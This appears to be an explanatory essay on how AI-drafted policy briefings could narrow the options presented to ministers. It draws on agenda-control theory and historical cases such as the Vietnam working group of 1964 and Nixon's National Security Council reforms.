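# How briefings drafted by AI could narrow the options senior officials consider

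## What is a policy briefing, and how does an assistant draft one?

A policy briefing is a short document that informs a senior official about an issue and usually asks for a decision. The official may be a minister, the head of an agency or, in Britain, a permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs a department. British civil servants call a briefing that asks for a decision a submission. Ministers take thousands of decisions in each parliament, mainly through submissions, according to Andrew Greenway's *Submissions of authority* (2017), which draws on his time in the civil service.

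Some people who write policy briefings now use an assistant, a product built on a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own). They use it to summarise documents, draft papers and suggest ideas. Senior officials mostly choose among options that someone else has written down, so changing how briefings are written could change the options they see.

### The parts of a briefing

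Each British department sets its own template, Baroness Anderson confirmed in *Cabinet Office* (2025), a written answer to the House of Lords. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's welfare ministry, released one in *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011). The first page gives the issue in at most 100 words, then the recommendation and the deadline. The discussion that follows must fit on two pages and take less than five minutes to read. It covers the background, arguments, costs, legal risks and handling, meaning how the department will manage the press, Parliament and interest groups after the decision is announced. The briefing ends with the names of those who approved it, the annexes and the list of people who get a copy.

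Martin Stanley's guide *Submissions* gives much the same order. Stanley explains that a minister who finds the recommendation sensible can glance at the rest or ignore it. He also advises drafters to word the recommendation so that the minister can answer yes or no.

The options therefore sit in the part that a hurried reader is most likely to skip. Governments differ on how many to include. Ireland's, in *Typical outputs from Phase 4*, asks for the top three or four and wants drafters always to consider doing nothing. Grenada's, in *Use of Submission Template*, requires at least three so that its Cabinet has a meaningful choice. Stanley wants the drafter to summarise "all the reasonably possible options". DWP named nine topics that every drafter had to consider, from financial implications to legal ones, but the range of options was not among them. It mentioned options only in its notes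 on writing the recommendation and the discussion, where it did ask for the reasons for discounting any.

### From the drafter to the minister

Most briefings begin with a request. In New Zealand it usually comes from the minister's office, according to *Writing for Ministers and Cabinet* (2024), by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Officials start other briefings when they spot a problem the minister ought to know about. In Victoria, Australia, the Victorian Public Sector Commission tells officers they may have to write the first draft and executives they may have to approve it.

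The draft then goes through clearance, during which other teams read it and agree to it or ask for changes. Greenway calls this a "gauntlet". The press office, finance, the permanent secretary, scientists, statisticians and economists may all want a say, and he had seen drafts circulate in a department for months without the minister knowing anyone was working on them. Special advisers, who are the minister's political appointees, can add their own comments; *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, a guide in the policy library APO, explains how. The paper then goes to the private office, the civil servants who manage the minister's time and papers, and from there into the red box of documents that the minister works through.

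A briefing can be summarised further before it reaches the minister. In *Making decisions in government*, a guide by the London think tank the Institute for Government, former cabinet minister David Davis complains of getting a five- or ten-page document with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary, then a handwritten note from the private secretary.

Along this route, a long list (the options considered during drafting) becomes an option list (the smaller number that reach the official). Much of the cutting probably happens at the drafter's desk, where it leaves the least trace. A drafter thinks of what the last submission proposed and what a charity has been asking for, adds an idea or two, and carries a handful forward. Clearance removes more options when finance objects to a cost or a lawyer to a risk, but those objections tend to leave comments in a file. For new regulation,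 the British government's *Template for options assessment* has a heading under which departments summarise the long list, although they may remove long-list options before publishing the final version. DWP's submission template had no such heading.

The Institute for Government reminds ministers that they are always entitled to ask for more options than a briefing lists. Greenway explains that they might not do so when the paper arrives late and officials need an answer now, because the minister must then either accept a delay or go along with the "pre-cooked recommendation".

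### How an assistant produces a draft

People usually turn to an assistant at the start of the drafting process, before anything is written. Its output depends on the underlying model, two sets of instructions and the documents it can access.

The model begins as a base model, which a developer trains only to continue text by predicting the next word. A base model asked for ways to reduce homelessness might carry on with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. In a later stage, called post-training, the developer teaches the model to answer by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of response that people, or other models, rate highly. This also shapes the usual length and tone of the model's answers, and which proposals it treats as respectable. The British government's guide for officials, *Prompt Engineering*, describes a model's response as a best guess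 that depends on what the user asked, how they asked it, and how the model was "initially trained and refined".

A supplier or department can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may not see. It could require every draft to include a "do nothing" option, or limit the draft to one page. Some departments add very little. *Redbox*, from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), describes an assistant of the same name that the British government built for its own staff. It reports that the team deliberately kept "the thinnest possible wrapper" around commercial models, because detailed prompts had led to confusing responses in too many unusual cases. That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it means that the model's default behaviour determines how many options appear and of what kind, unless the user asks for something else.

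The user then makes a request. The Australian Treasury's *Prompting tips* (2025) gives officials a sample opening: "Act as a policy advisor preparing a ministerial brief." An official who opens this way is asking for a finished brief, and finished briefs tend to contain three or four options. If the official first asked the same model for thirty rough ideas, the eventual brief might look quite different.

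Last, the assistant may draw on documents. In retrieval, it fetches documents, or the passages in them that best match the request, and gives them to the model to use as it writes. As of April 2025, Redbox did not search the internet, so it used only the material the civil servant had supplied. It converted every file to plain text, and DSIT warned that this could remove tables and footnotes, which is where an earlier paper might have listed rejected options. The Australian Treasury recommends naming the documents to use, to guard against false statements. This is good advice, but the more closely a draft follows the documents, the more its options are limited to those the documents already discuss.

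The model then writes the draft piece by piece, each word depending on everything before it. It may survey the possible options before choosing among them, but this procedure doesn't require it to. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can raise and discard options there without the official reading them. Assistants that work as agents take over more of the job, carrying out several steps unaided. In *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, the Institute for Government foresaw agents that would search the internet for good information about benefits reform and compile it into the first draft of a submission. Models can now do this, and a drafter who delegates the search as well as the writing knows less about what the search left out.

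### Twelve options and a draft with four

Suppose a housing minister asks how to cut homelessness. A civil servant gives the question and some files to an assistant, which drafts a briefing with four options. The feasible set is all the courses of action that the government could lawfully and practically take, whether or not anyone has written them down. Suppose it contains twelve. The example is invented, and real feasible sets have no clear boundary, but it lets us count the options.

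| Feasible option | In the assistant's draft | A human drafter would have listed it | The minister would have wanted to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more social housing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay councils to prevent evictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give rough sleepers a permanent home, with support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add hostel places | Yes | No | No |
| Raise state help with rent | No | Yes | Yes |
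| Leave policy as it is | No | Yes | No |
| Cap rent increases | No | No | Yes |
| Stop prisons and hospitals discharging people to the street | No | No | Yes |
| Lengthen notice periods for tenants | No | No | No |
| Buy or lease empty homes | No | No | No |
| Convert disused offices | No | No | No |
| Extend housing help to migrants who cannot now get it | No | No | No |

Eight of the twelve are missing, which sounds worse than it is. Two pages cannot hold twelve options with their costs and risks, and leaving out bad ideas is part of a drafter's job. Greenway imagines an official telling a minister that there are three ways to change a regulation, one illegal and one imbecilic, and recommending the one that remains. Useful filtering is like that: someone considered the option and dropped it for a reason they could give if asked. (How much filtering a briefing needs depends partly on its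 being a paper at all. Greenway points to the 2050 Calculator, a tool from Britain's former energy department that let ministers choose among more than 20,000 versions of the future energy system.)

Narrowing occurs when an option list covers less of the feasible set than it would have if people had drafted it without the assistant. In the table, the assistant's list has four options and the human list would have had five, so the narrowing by count is small. The assistant's list also lacks a type of option, because all four of its options spend money on buildings or services, while the human drafter would have included one that works through household incomes. Option completeness can mean how much of the feasible set a list covers or how many of the set's distinct types it includes.

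Whether a briefing's list of options is too narrow depends on what it is compared with. Almost every briefing leaves out some feasible options, and nobody can write down the full set. What is feasible also changes. In September 2026 three senior British ministers wrote to all their colleagues, in *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), that a minister may act wherever there is a "tenable legal argument", even at high legal risk, and that government lawyers should suggest alternatives when a proposal runs into a serious legal barrier. An option that a cautious lawyer would have ruled out in August may have become feasible in September, and an assistant working from older files could still treat it as unavailable.

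To judge whether the assistant made things worse, we have to compare the options it listed with those a human drafter would have listed. That baseline is not high. The Institute for Government introduces its November 2026 report *How to improve the ministerial submissions system* by calling that system "outdated and dysfunctional". We also usually can't observe the baseline, because nobody goes back to write the human version once the assistant has written the draft.

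Another baseline is what the minister would have wanted to see. It has the strongest democratic justification, since the minister answers for the decision. By this baseline, the table shows three gaps. The human drafter would also have left two of them, the rent cap and the rule on discharges, so the assistant is to blame for only one. But ministers cannot want to see an option they have never heard of, and a drafter who used only this baseline would leave out everything unwelcome.

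### What would have to be true

For the worry about AI-drafted briefings to be right, four things must all hold:

1. Drafts written with assistants reach senior officials.
2. The option lists in those drafts are narrower than the lists people would have written.
3. Reviewers do not restore what is missing.
4. Decisions change as a result.

There is already some evidence that officials use AI to draft policy papers. The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby (2026), in *Treasury*, told Parliament that officials there use AI tools, alongside other evidence and challenge, to produce policy drafts. In another written answer, Ian Murray (2026), in *Ministers*, confirmed that official guidance covers how to prompt an assistant for a draft submission. Neither said how many such papers had reached a minister.

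The Institute for Government judged that models tend towards "standard" answers and are unlikely to offer more radical ones unless the user pushes them to. This was an opinion about the models of early 2025, not based on any count of options. In the same paper, the Institute also imagined officials curating a long list of options generated by a model, which could leave the minister with more choice than before.

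Many people read the draft during its long route through clearance, which ought to help with the third link. According to Murray, officials must check that the draft is accurate and relevant and that its sources are verified. The homelessness draft could pass all of these checks with options missing, because each of the four it includes might be accurate, relevant and properly sourced. A reviewer using a template might notice that "leave policy as it is" has gone, but the template wouldn't help them notice that rent caps are missing, because no template lists them.

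A missing option affects the decision only if the minister would have chosen it, or if seeing it would have changed the choice among the others. In a made-up example, 500 of 1,000 submissions start with an assistant, and 200 of those lack an option that a person would have listed. Reviewers restore the option in 150 cases, and the minister would have picked it in five of the remaining 50. The result depends heavily on the reviewers. If they caught only 50 omissions, and ministers would still have picked the missing option one time in ten, 15 decisions would change instead of five.

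## Why does it matter who lists the options?

Whoever lists the options has some power over a decision, because they choose which ones the decision-maker sees. Political scientists call this agenda control. They worked out how it operates decades before AI could draft briefings, mostly by thinking about elections and public budgets. It isn't obvious how much of their work applies to AI, because the people in their theories nearly always want a particular outcome, and an AI may not.

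### Defining the alternatives

The American political scientist Schattschneider (1960) wrote in *The Displacement of Conflicts* that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." He was writing about what political parties fight over, not about ministers' papers. If the same electorate is divided by region instead of by class, a different majority wins. He thought a modern society has billions of potential conflicts, but only a few can become live issues because people who unite over one have to play down others. So whoever decides what the fight is about has a large influence on who wins.

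In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, an address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) had already described organization as "the mobilization of bias". Legislatures and parties make some conflicts easy to pursue and others almost impossible. He added that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict is to provide no arena for it.

In a briefing, the nearest equivalent is the statement of the issue, which the drafter usually writes before the options. Suppose a health minister receives a paper on how to add hospital beds. It could list every feasible way to add them and still include nothing about keeping people out of hospital. Framing, the way a drafter describes a problem, makes some options look relevant and others not.

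In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) used a similar idea to criticise how scholars measured power. Sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists kept finding that many people shared it. Bachrach and Baratz argued that both groups had overlooked a form of power. Some people win decisions, but some can also shape a community's values and procedures so that only "safe" issues come up for decision. They later named this nondecision-making.

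It is hard to study a decision that never took place. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of their work, objected that their approach did not help empirical research and drew attention to the minutiae of political action. That seems a fair complaint about studies of whole towns. Briefings are a little easier to study, because a researcher can compare the long list with the option list and see which options were dropped, though the comparison won't reveal an option that nobody thought of.

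### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) used a model to work out how large this power is. In it, a committee or public body proposes a budget to voters, who can accept or reject it but cannot change it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law, such as last year's budget or zero. The proposer, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. Their typical setter is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that schools need the money.

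A single minister could take the voters' place in this example. The minister's ideal budget is 50, present spending is 20 and the drafter wants 100. In this example, the minister dislikes overspending as much as underspending, so only a budget's distance from 50 matters. Present spending is 30 away from the ideal, so the minister will accept any budget from 20 to 80.

The drafter knows this and offers 80. The minister would have chosen 50 if the drafter had listed it, but accepts 80, and spending quadruples. The minister is no happier than before, because 80 is as far from 50 as 20 was. Romer and Rosenthal assume that people who are indifferent say yes, but a cautious drafter could offer 79 instead.

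How much the drafter gains depends on the fallback:

| Present spending | Budgets the minister would accept | The drafter's best offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 only | None, so spending stays at 50 |

If the minister's ideal budget is *m* and present spending is a lower figure *q*, the highest budget the minister will accept is 2*m* − *q*. The worse the fallback is for the minister, the more the drafter can get. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that was meant to cut waste by making agencies justify their programmes from nothing every few years. They concluded that the reform might instead strengthen the agencies, because a legislator who faces the loss of an entire programme will approve almost any budget for it.

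The same reasoning suggests that agenda control is strongest in a crisis, when doing nothing would be terrible. The drafter can also get their way by exaggerating how bad things are. If the drafter convinces the minister that the present budget is as bad as a budget of 10 would be, the minister will accept a budget of up to 90.

Adding options doesn't necessarily help. If the drafter lists 5, 80 and 95, the minister, who wants 50, still chooses 80, since the other two both miss by 45. That list would satisfy Grenada's rule that Cabinet must see at least three options. A list of only 55 and 80 would break the rule but serve the minister far better, because 55 misses by only 5.

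### What the minister can do about it

Romer and Rosenthal assumed a setter who faces one vote, knows exactly what the voters want and has no rival. They acknowledged these limits, and their follow-up paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), considers uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. A minister has more freedom than the voters in their model and can, for example, amend a proposal by crossing out 80 and writing 50.

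Thinking of an unlisted sum of money takes no imagination, because everyone knows there are numbers between 20 and 80. Thinking of an unlisted kind of policy is harder. A minister who reads about a sugar tax and a ban on junk food advertising can't arrive at better school meals by looking for a midpoint between the two. So the power to amend protects ministers well when options differ only in amount, but much less well when the missing option is a different kind of policy.

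Rivals can help too. Suppose the finance ministry wants the budget as low as possible and can add its own option. It proposes 25, which is 25 away from the minister's ideal of 50 and so beats the spending department's 80, which is 30 away. The spending department comes down to 70, finance goes up to 35, and they keep going until they meet at around 50. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would have this effect on a whole electorate. It is easier to see why it would with one minister and two determined rivals, as long as both get their options into the paper.

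A drafter who doesn't know what the minister wants also has a reason to list more. Say present spending is again 20, and the drafter thinks there are three chances in four that the minister's ideal is 30 and one in four that it is 50. A minister whose ideal is 30 would accept nothing above 40. The drafter's choices work out like this, if ties go the drafter's way:

- Offer only 80. The minister probably refuses, and spending averages 35.
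- Offer only 40. The minister accepts in either case, and spending is 40.
- Offer both 40 and 60. The minister whose ideal is 30 takes 40, the one whose ideal is 50 takes 60, and spending averages 45.

In this case, even a drafter who cares only about getting a bigger budget does best with the longer list. If the odds are reversed, so that the minister's ideal is probably 50, the drafter does better by offering only 80, which gives an average budget of 65 instead of 55.

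Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, proved much more general results of this sort. Under some conditions, the proposer does best by offering everything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, which largely cancels the advantage of making the proposal. This happens, for example, when the likelihood of a point being the decider's ideal falls steadily from the status quo to the proposer's ideal. Under other conditions, the proposer does best by offering only the proposer's own ideal. They also found that proposers offer more choice when they are more afraid of losing out through a veto, and less when they expect the decider to agree with them. A minister might therefore get the shortest lists from drafters who see the minister as an ally.

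Some experimental evidence suggests that agenda control has limits. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, ran experiments in which one party had sole control of a voting body's agenda. That party could use its control to bargain, but could not simply impose its favourite option. Where a Cabinet committee decides by a series of votes, the agenda setter's power also depends on how members vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes earlier theory in which the setter is nearly a dictator if everyone votes sincerely and much weaker if everyone votes strategically. It then shows that the setter recovers some influence when the rules permit more kinds of agenda.

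### Formal and real authority

Amending a list, asking for a longer one and consulting a rival all take time, and the minister must first suspect that something is missing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a boss may do none of these things, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A minister always has formal authority over a submission, but the drafter may have real authority over it.

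Their model has a boss, a subordinate and several possible projects, which all look alike until someone investigates them. Each person decides how much effort to spend on finding out what the projects are worth. The subordinate then chooses which projects to tell the boss about. A boss who has done the research picks the best project. A boss who hasn't will approve whatever the subordinate recommends, because at least one of the other projects is bad enough that picking blindly would be worse.

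Before subtracting the cost of the boss's own research, the boss can expect to gain

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Here *B* is the value to the boss of the boss's favourite project, *E* is the probability that the boss finds out what the projects are worth, and *e* is the probability that the subordinate does. *α*, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, is the share of *B* that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, and it measures how closely their interests match.

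Suppose a minister masters one paper in ten, the drafter knows the subject nine times in ten, and congruence is 0.7. The minister makes a real choice in 10% of cases and approves the drafter's choice in 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The minister gets about 67% of the value that perfect knowledge would have brought. Mastering three papers in ten would raise this to 74%, while raising congruence to 0.9 instead would raise it to 83%. The figures are invented, but they show why a busy minister might sensibly put more effort into finding a drafter with similar aims than into reading more papers.

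Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency, both common for ministers, shift real authority to the subordinate. They do not conclude that bosses should supervise everything, because subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. This part of the argument applies poorly to an AI assistant, because a model does not do worse research after a minister rejects its draft, although the civil servant using it might.

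### What a missing option costs

The cost of an omission is simpler to define than the power behind it:

loss from omission = value of the best feasible option − value of the best listed option.

Both values are those the minister would assign with enough information. For example, the minister might value four feasible options at 10, 7, 6 and 2. If the list lacks only the first, the loss is 3. If it lacks only the last two, the loss is zero, because the minister would not have chosen them anyway. The loss is zero whenever the missing options are all worse than the best one listed, however many are missing.

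In the budget example, the minister loses one unit of value for each unit the budget is from 50, so a list with only 80 on it leads to a loss of 30. Being able to refuse every option limits the minister's loss to the difference in value between the best feasible option and leaving things alone. A drafter who offers only 80 causes the largest loss this limit allows.

The formula leaves a few things out. An option the minister would never choose can still be useful, for instance if it shows that the leading option is overpriced. The minister may also choose badly from a good list. And every extra option takes time to read, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms makes the minister less likely to understand any of them. A loss of zero therefore doesn't prove that a briefing is good, and listing every option is the wrong way to fix a positive loss.

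### A drafter with no stake in the outcome

Romer and Rosenthal took their idea of the budget-seeking official from the economist William Niskanen. According to Bendor and Moe (1985), Niskanen assumed that bureaucrats value larger budgets, have a near monopoly on information about true costs, know exactly how much of their services the legislature wants, and make take-it-or-leave-it proposals.

Most of this describes an AI assistant poorly. An assistant gains nothing from a larger budget. It has the department's cost figures only if someone supplies them, and it can predict what a particular minister would accept only if the prompt or files contain some indication. It does write a list of options, as an agenda-setter would, but a civil servant can rewrite that list before it goes any further.

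The people who use or configure the assistant may well have a stake in which options officials see. A civil servant can ask for twenty ideas and pass on only the three that suit the department, and whoever writes the system prompt can rule out a whole class of proposal. Either would be ordinary agenda control with a new tool, and the older theories would apply to the person doing it.

A briefing may omit an option unintentionally, merely because of the files, the user's request or the model's training. The minister loses just as much as if someone had hidden the option, since the formula has no term for intention. But unintended omissions lack the strategic bias that makes Romer and Rosenthal's drafter so harmful.

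A small calculation shows how much that bias can matter. If the minister values twelve feasible options at 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, a drafter who picks four at random will miss the best one two times out of three. But the best of the four will still be worth 10.4 on average, a loss of only 1.6. If the drafter instead wants the option the minister values at 4, and lists it with the three options below it, the best one listed is worth only 4 and the loss is 8.

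On this reasoning, an assistant could easily serve the minister better than an official with an agenda. If it listed budgets of 30, 60 and 90 just because they are evenly spaced, the minister would choose 60 and lose 10, compared with the 30 the minister would lose with the drafter who offered only 80.

But the calculation assumes that the assistant omits options at random, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Training gives models stable habits. If a model habitually leaves out regulation, a minister who tends to prefer regulation will repeatedly lose heavily, without anyone intending it. The same habit could affect every department that uses the model, whereas officials in different departments tend to want different things.

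Unintended omissions may also be harder to correct than deliberate ones. A minister who knows that a department wants a budget of 100 can guess that the paper leaves out lower budgets, and can ask the finance ministry for one. It is harder to guess what an AI assistant has left out. Rivals will still restore the options they care about, since the finance ministry, for example, wants a lower budget whoever wrote the draft. But an option is much less likely to be restored if nobody who clears the paper supports it.

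## How did human advisers narrow the options before AI?

People who brief presidents and ministers have often left options out, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because everyone involved shared the same assumptions. The best evidence comes from American decisions about war, because the government has published many of the drafts, memos and minutes behind them. These decisions aren't typical, since they took weeks of meetings and had a president's full attention, but hardly anyone outside a department sees the full list of options that an ordinary submission was narrowed down from.

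### Where a president's options come from

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and a small group of advisers argued for a week about what to do and settled on a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explains this decision in three ways. In the rational policy model, a government acts like one person who compares the options and picks the best. In the organisational process model, a government is a collection of large organisations that can each do little beyond what they have already rehearsed. In the bureaucratic politics model, a decision is the result of bargaining between officials who want different things.

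The organisational model helps explain where the list of options comes from, which the rational model takes for granted. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a small, "surgical" air strike. The Air Force's plan called for as many as 500 flights and covered not only the missile sites but also storage depots, airports and, to please the Navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. When Kennedy asked the Air Force once more about a surgical strike, a general told him that it could not guarantee more than 90% effectiveness.

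According to Allison, the Air Force had classed the missiles in Cuba as "mobile" and so ruled out a surgical strike without studying it carefully. In the second week of the Cuban missile crisis, civilian experts looked again and found that moving the missiles would take six days. The strike then became an option, but the blockade was already under way.

The Air Force planners may not have been trying to steer the President. They already had plans for dealing with Castro, and they usually aimed to be sure of destroying the target. In Allison's starker example from 1914, Tsar Nicholas II could order the Russian army to mobilise fully or not at all, because it was not organised to mobilise partially.

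In the bureaucratic politics model, junior officials act as advocates when they frame most problems and specify the alternatives. Allison describes this with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit." When the armed services quarrelled over the B-36 bomber, an admiral predictably called the plane a bad gamble with national security, while the Secretary of the Air Force, just as predictably, praised its power to destroy distant targets.

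Somebody has to work out the details of an option before a president can choose it, and that person can make it look better or worse. This is true whether or not Allison's models are right, and they have had plenty of critics. Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected to the school of thought that portrays the president as trapped by a permanent government. *Rethinking Allison's Models* concludes that all three models need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that even the revised edition of Allison's later book fails to explain the crisis.

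Morton Halperin, who directed policy planning staffs for Presidents Johnson, Nixon and Clinton, knew these contests from the inside. He is the lead author of a well-known book about them, Halperin, Clapp and Kanter's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*. Officials have controlled which options a president sees in at least five ways:

- They rule out an option early because it conflicts with existing policy.
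- They mention an option but never develop it, so that it has no plan or costs when the president comes to decide.
- They develop it in a form that the president is unlikely to choose.
- They let rival options grow more alike until the president is choosing between versions of one policy.
- They put the option they favour between two unacceptable ones.

None of these requires the take-it-or-leave-it power of Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter. A president can amend the list of options or send it back and still not notice which options were removed.

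### Three options for Vietnam

By late 1964 the United States was supporting South Vietnam against communist insurgents backed by the North. Just before that November's presidential election, Lyndon Johnson set up a working group of officials from several departments to re-examine the whole policy and give him alternatives. William Bundy and John McNaughton drafted the group's main paper, according to the Office of the Historian's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*, a list of the surviving documents.

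The group worked on three options, which changed during the month. This account comes from *Military Pressures Against NVN*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

| Option | As first drafted | By the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| A | Carry on as now, with reprisals for major attacks | The same, plus some low-level pressure on the North |
| B | Heavy, sustained attacks on the North, with talks only if the bombing could continue | Faster and less flexible attacks, with talks in effect dropped |
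| C | A modest campaign to bring the North to the negotiating table, suspended if talks began | Stronger attacks and tougher terms, much like the first version of B |

All three now included attacks on the North. All three also set conditions for negotiation that the Pentagon Papers' historians considered entirely unrealistic.

The historians identified four other courses that the group might have put to Johnson:

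- The United States could have begun to withdraw. This option barely surfaced, because it contradicted an existing presidential policy of keeping South Vietnam independent and non-communist.
- It could have fought a massive war in both North and South. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, leaned this way early on, but others thought the costs and risks too high.
- It could have put a low ceiling on the number of Americans in the South and built a stronger base elsewhere, possibly in Thailand.
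- It could have bombed the North briefly and very visibly, as a last effort to save the South, and then negotiated a compromise when the bombing failed.

The group briefly considered the last two as fallback positions but never developed them. Its paper on American objectives included a compromise and a rationale for withdrawal, but the Joint Chiefs' representative objected so forcefully that the group played them down. Only weeks before, officials had considered a wider range in an October paper, described in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which had five options, three of them involving some kind of negotiation. The working group incorporated that paper into its work on 7 November.

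One option seems to have disappeared during a single meeting. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Johnson on 19 November that the planners were looking at three broad alternatives, the first of which was "a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable". When Johnson asked to hear the three again, William Bundy listed options A, B and C. None of them was such a settlement, and as far as the record shows, nobody remarked on the difference. Rusk then assured the President that no option would gain "irresistible momentum" at the expense of the others.

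On 1 December Johnson approved a first phase of limited action and, in principle, a second phase of gradually escalating air strikes. The Pentagon Papers conclude that his advisers had compromised on a single proposal, "thereby precluding any real Presidential choice among viable options." They attribute the decision to bomb as much to the lack of other proposals as to any compelling argument for it. In January even William Bundy, who still supported the strikes, claimed only that they had "some faint hope" of really improving the situation.

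Checking the working group's facts would not have exposed the gap in its options. In its *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (1964), the CIA called the group's intelligence judgments generally sound and "untrammeled by policy wish". The Pentagon Papers give a less favorable account, in which the group gave more weight to the military effect of bombing after the Joint Chiefs' representative complained. But even a perfectly accurate assessment of bombing would not have put withdrawal on the list.

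The advisers may not have been narrowing Johnson's choice against his will. The political scientist Alexander George (1972) noted in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* that the sources disagree. In one account, Johnson's advisers converged on bombing although he had asked for all the options. In others, he had made clear more than once that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. The Pentagon Papers' historians also thought the White House was probably giving the group some guidance. If so, Johnson got roughly the list he had asked for. But a president who has signalled that he won't consider withdrawal may still need to know what its consequences would be.

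### The favoured option in the middle

Rusk described the third alternative, which became Option C, as "in between". Drafters have long known to put the option they favour in the middle. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) quotes a history of the Vietnam War by Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, who described policy papers "loaded with false options", which put humiliating defeat at one end, total war at the other, and the real proposal between them.

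The device works because readers can reject both extremes without much thought and still feel they have made a choice. The paper also looks thorough because it ranges from doing very little to doing everything. But most of the feasible options usually lie between the extremes, and the drafter has listed only one of them. During the Vietnam War, that option was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment. Each step looked reasonable next to total withdrawal or dramatic escalation, and over the years they added up to an enormous war that no single paper had proposed.

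The November 1964 list was narrower than the pattern Gelb and Betts describe. Advisers had removed both defeat and total war before Johnson saw it, and even the outer options were only milder and harsher forms of pressure.

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, gave President Obama three options: 10,000 to 11,000 more troops, mostly to train Afghan forces; 40,000 to fight the insurgency; or 85,000 for a more ambitious campaign. He asked for 40,000. All three options added troops, and none fell between 11,000 and 40,000. Obama sent 30,000 and ordered them to begin leaving after 18 months.

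The device did not fully work, because Obama could pick a number that was not on the list, as a minister can with a budget. It was also familiar. Earlier that year Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, had given Obama's senior advisers a similar list after his own review of the war. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, "Everyone recognized this for the stunt it was." An experienced reader who expects the favoured option to be in the middle can look harder at the alternatives. Still, 30,000 is much closer to 40,000 than to 11,000, and a president may have started from the list even if he thinks he resisted it.

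Suspicion between planners and the White House can make the lists of options worse. In an article by Rosa Brooks, discussed in The National Interest, a former White House official described what happens when a president habitually splits the difference. Planners who need 50,000 troops and expect the White House to halve every request will ask for 100,000. If the White House then learns to divide by four, they will presumably ask for 200,000. By that stage, no figure on the list shows what anyone thinks the mission needs. The National Interest found it difficult to judge from outside whether this had happened in 2009.

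### Nixon's attempt to see all the options

In December 1968, shortly before he took office as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger sent Nixon a plan for reorganising the National Security Council (NSC), the body in which presidents discuss foreign policy with their senior advisers. *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972* (2006) reprints the plan and notes that a former NSC staff member credited Halperin with drafting it. The plan criticised Johnson's habit of deciding policy over a Tuesday lunch, with no guarantee that his advisers had considered all the relevant alternatives. It called for NSC papers to offer a wide range of feasible options and avoid the "all-too-frequent practice" of using extreme alternatives as straw men.

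Under the plan, the White House would order a study of a problem, and officials from several agencies would write it. Before the paper went to the NSC, a Review Group would check that it deserved the Council's attention, had its facts right and included all the relevant alternatives. The group was not to look for "a compromise or consensus which hides alternatives", which is what had happened in November 1964. A small planning staff could also bring in outside consultants to develop options the departments had not thought of.

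The system had at least one clear success. George cites an account of how Nixon came to renounce biological weapons. Within the government, only the Army really wanted them, and mainly the branch that specialised in them. But neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State was willing to accept the political consequences of recommending a change, so the question had not reached the President. The White House then ordered a study, which brought the question to him without any department having to sponsor the option.

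The straw men persisted under the new system, and George listed several observers who complained about them while Nixon was still in office. Someone still had to decide which alternatives were relevant enough to include in each paper, and the system moved that power to the person running it. Kissinger chaired the Review Group, and the Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon's Transformation of the National Security Council* acknowledges that a chairman who set the agendas and controlled the flow of information also ended up making a good deal of the policy. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the volume containing Kissinger's plan, Nixon and Kissinger designed the system to concentrate decisions in the President's hands, and it caused friction with the Departments of State and Defense.

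Britain had a different problem before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Officials had written options down, but most of the ministers who shared responsibility for the decision never got to weigh the military ones. A Cabinet Office options paper written a year before the invasion compared tougher containment of Saddam Hussein with several ways of removing him. The public inquiry chaired by John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, found that the Cabinet had no substantive discussion of the military options until days before the invasion, although Tony Blair had promised one.

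### Giving each option an advocate

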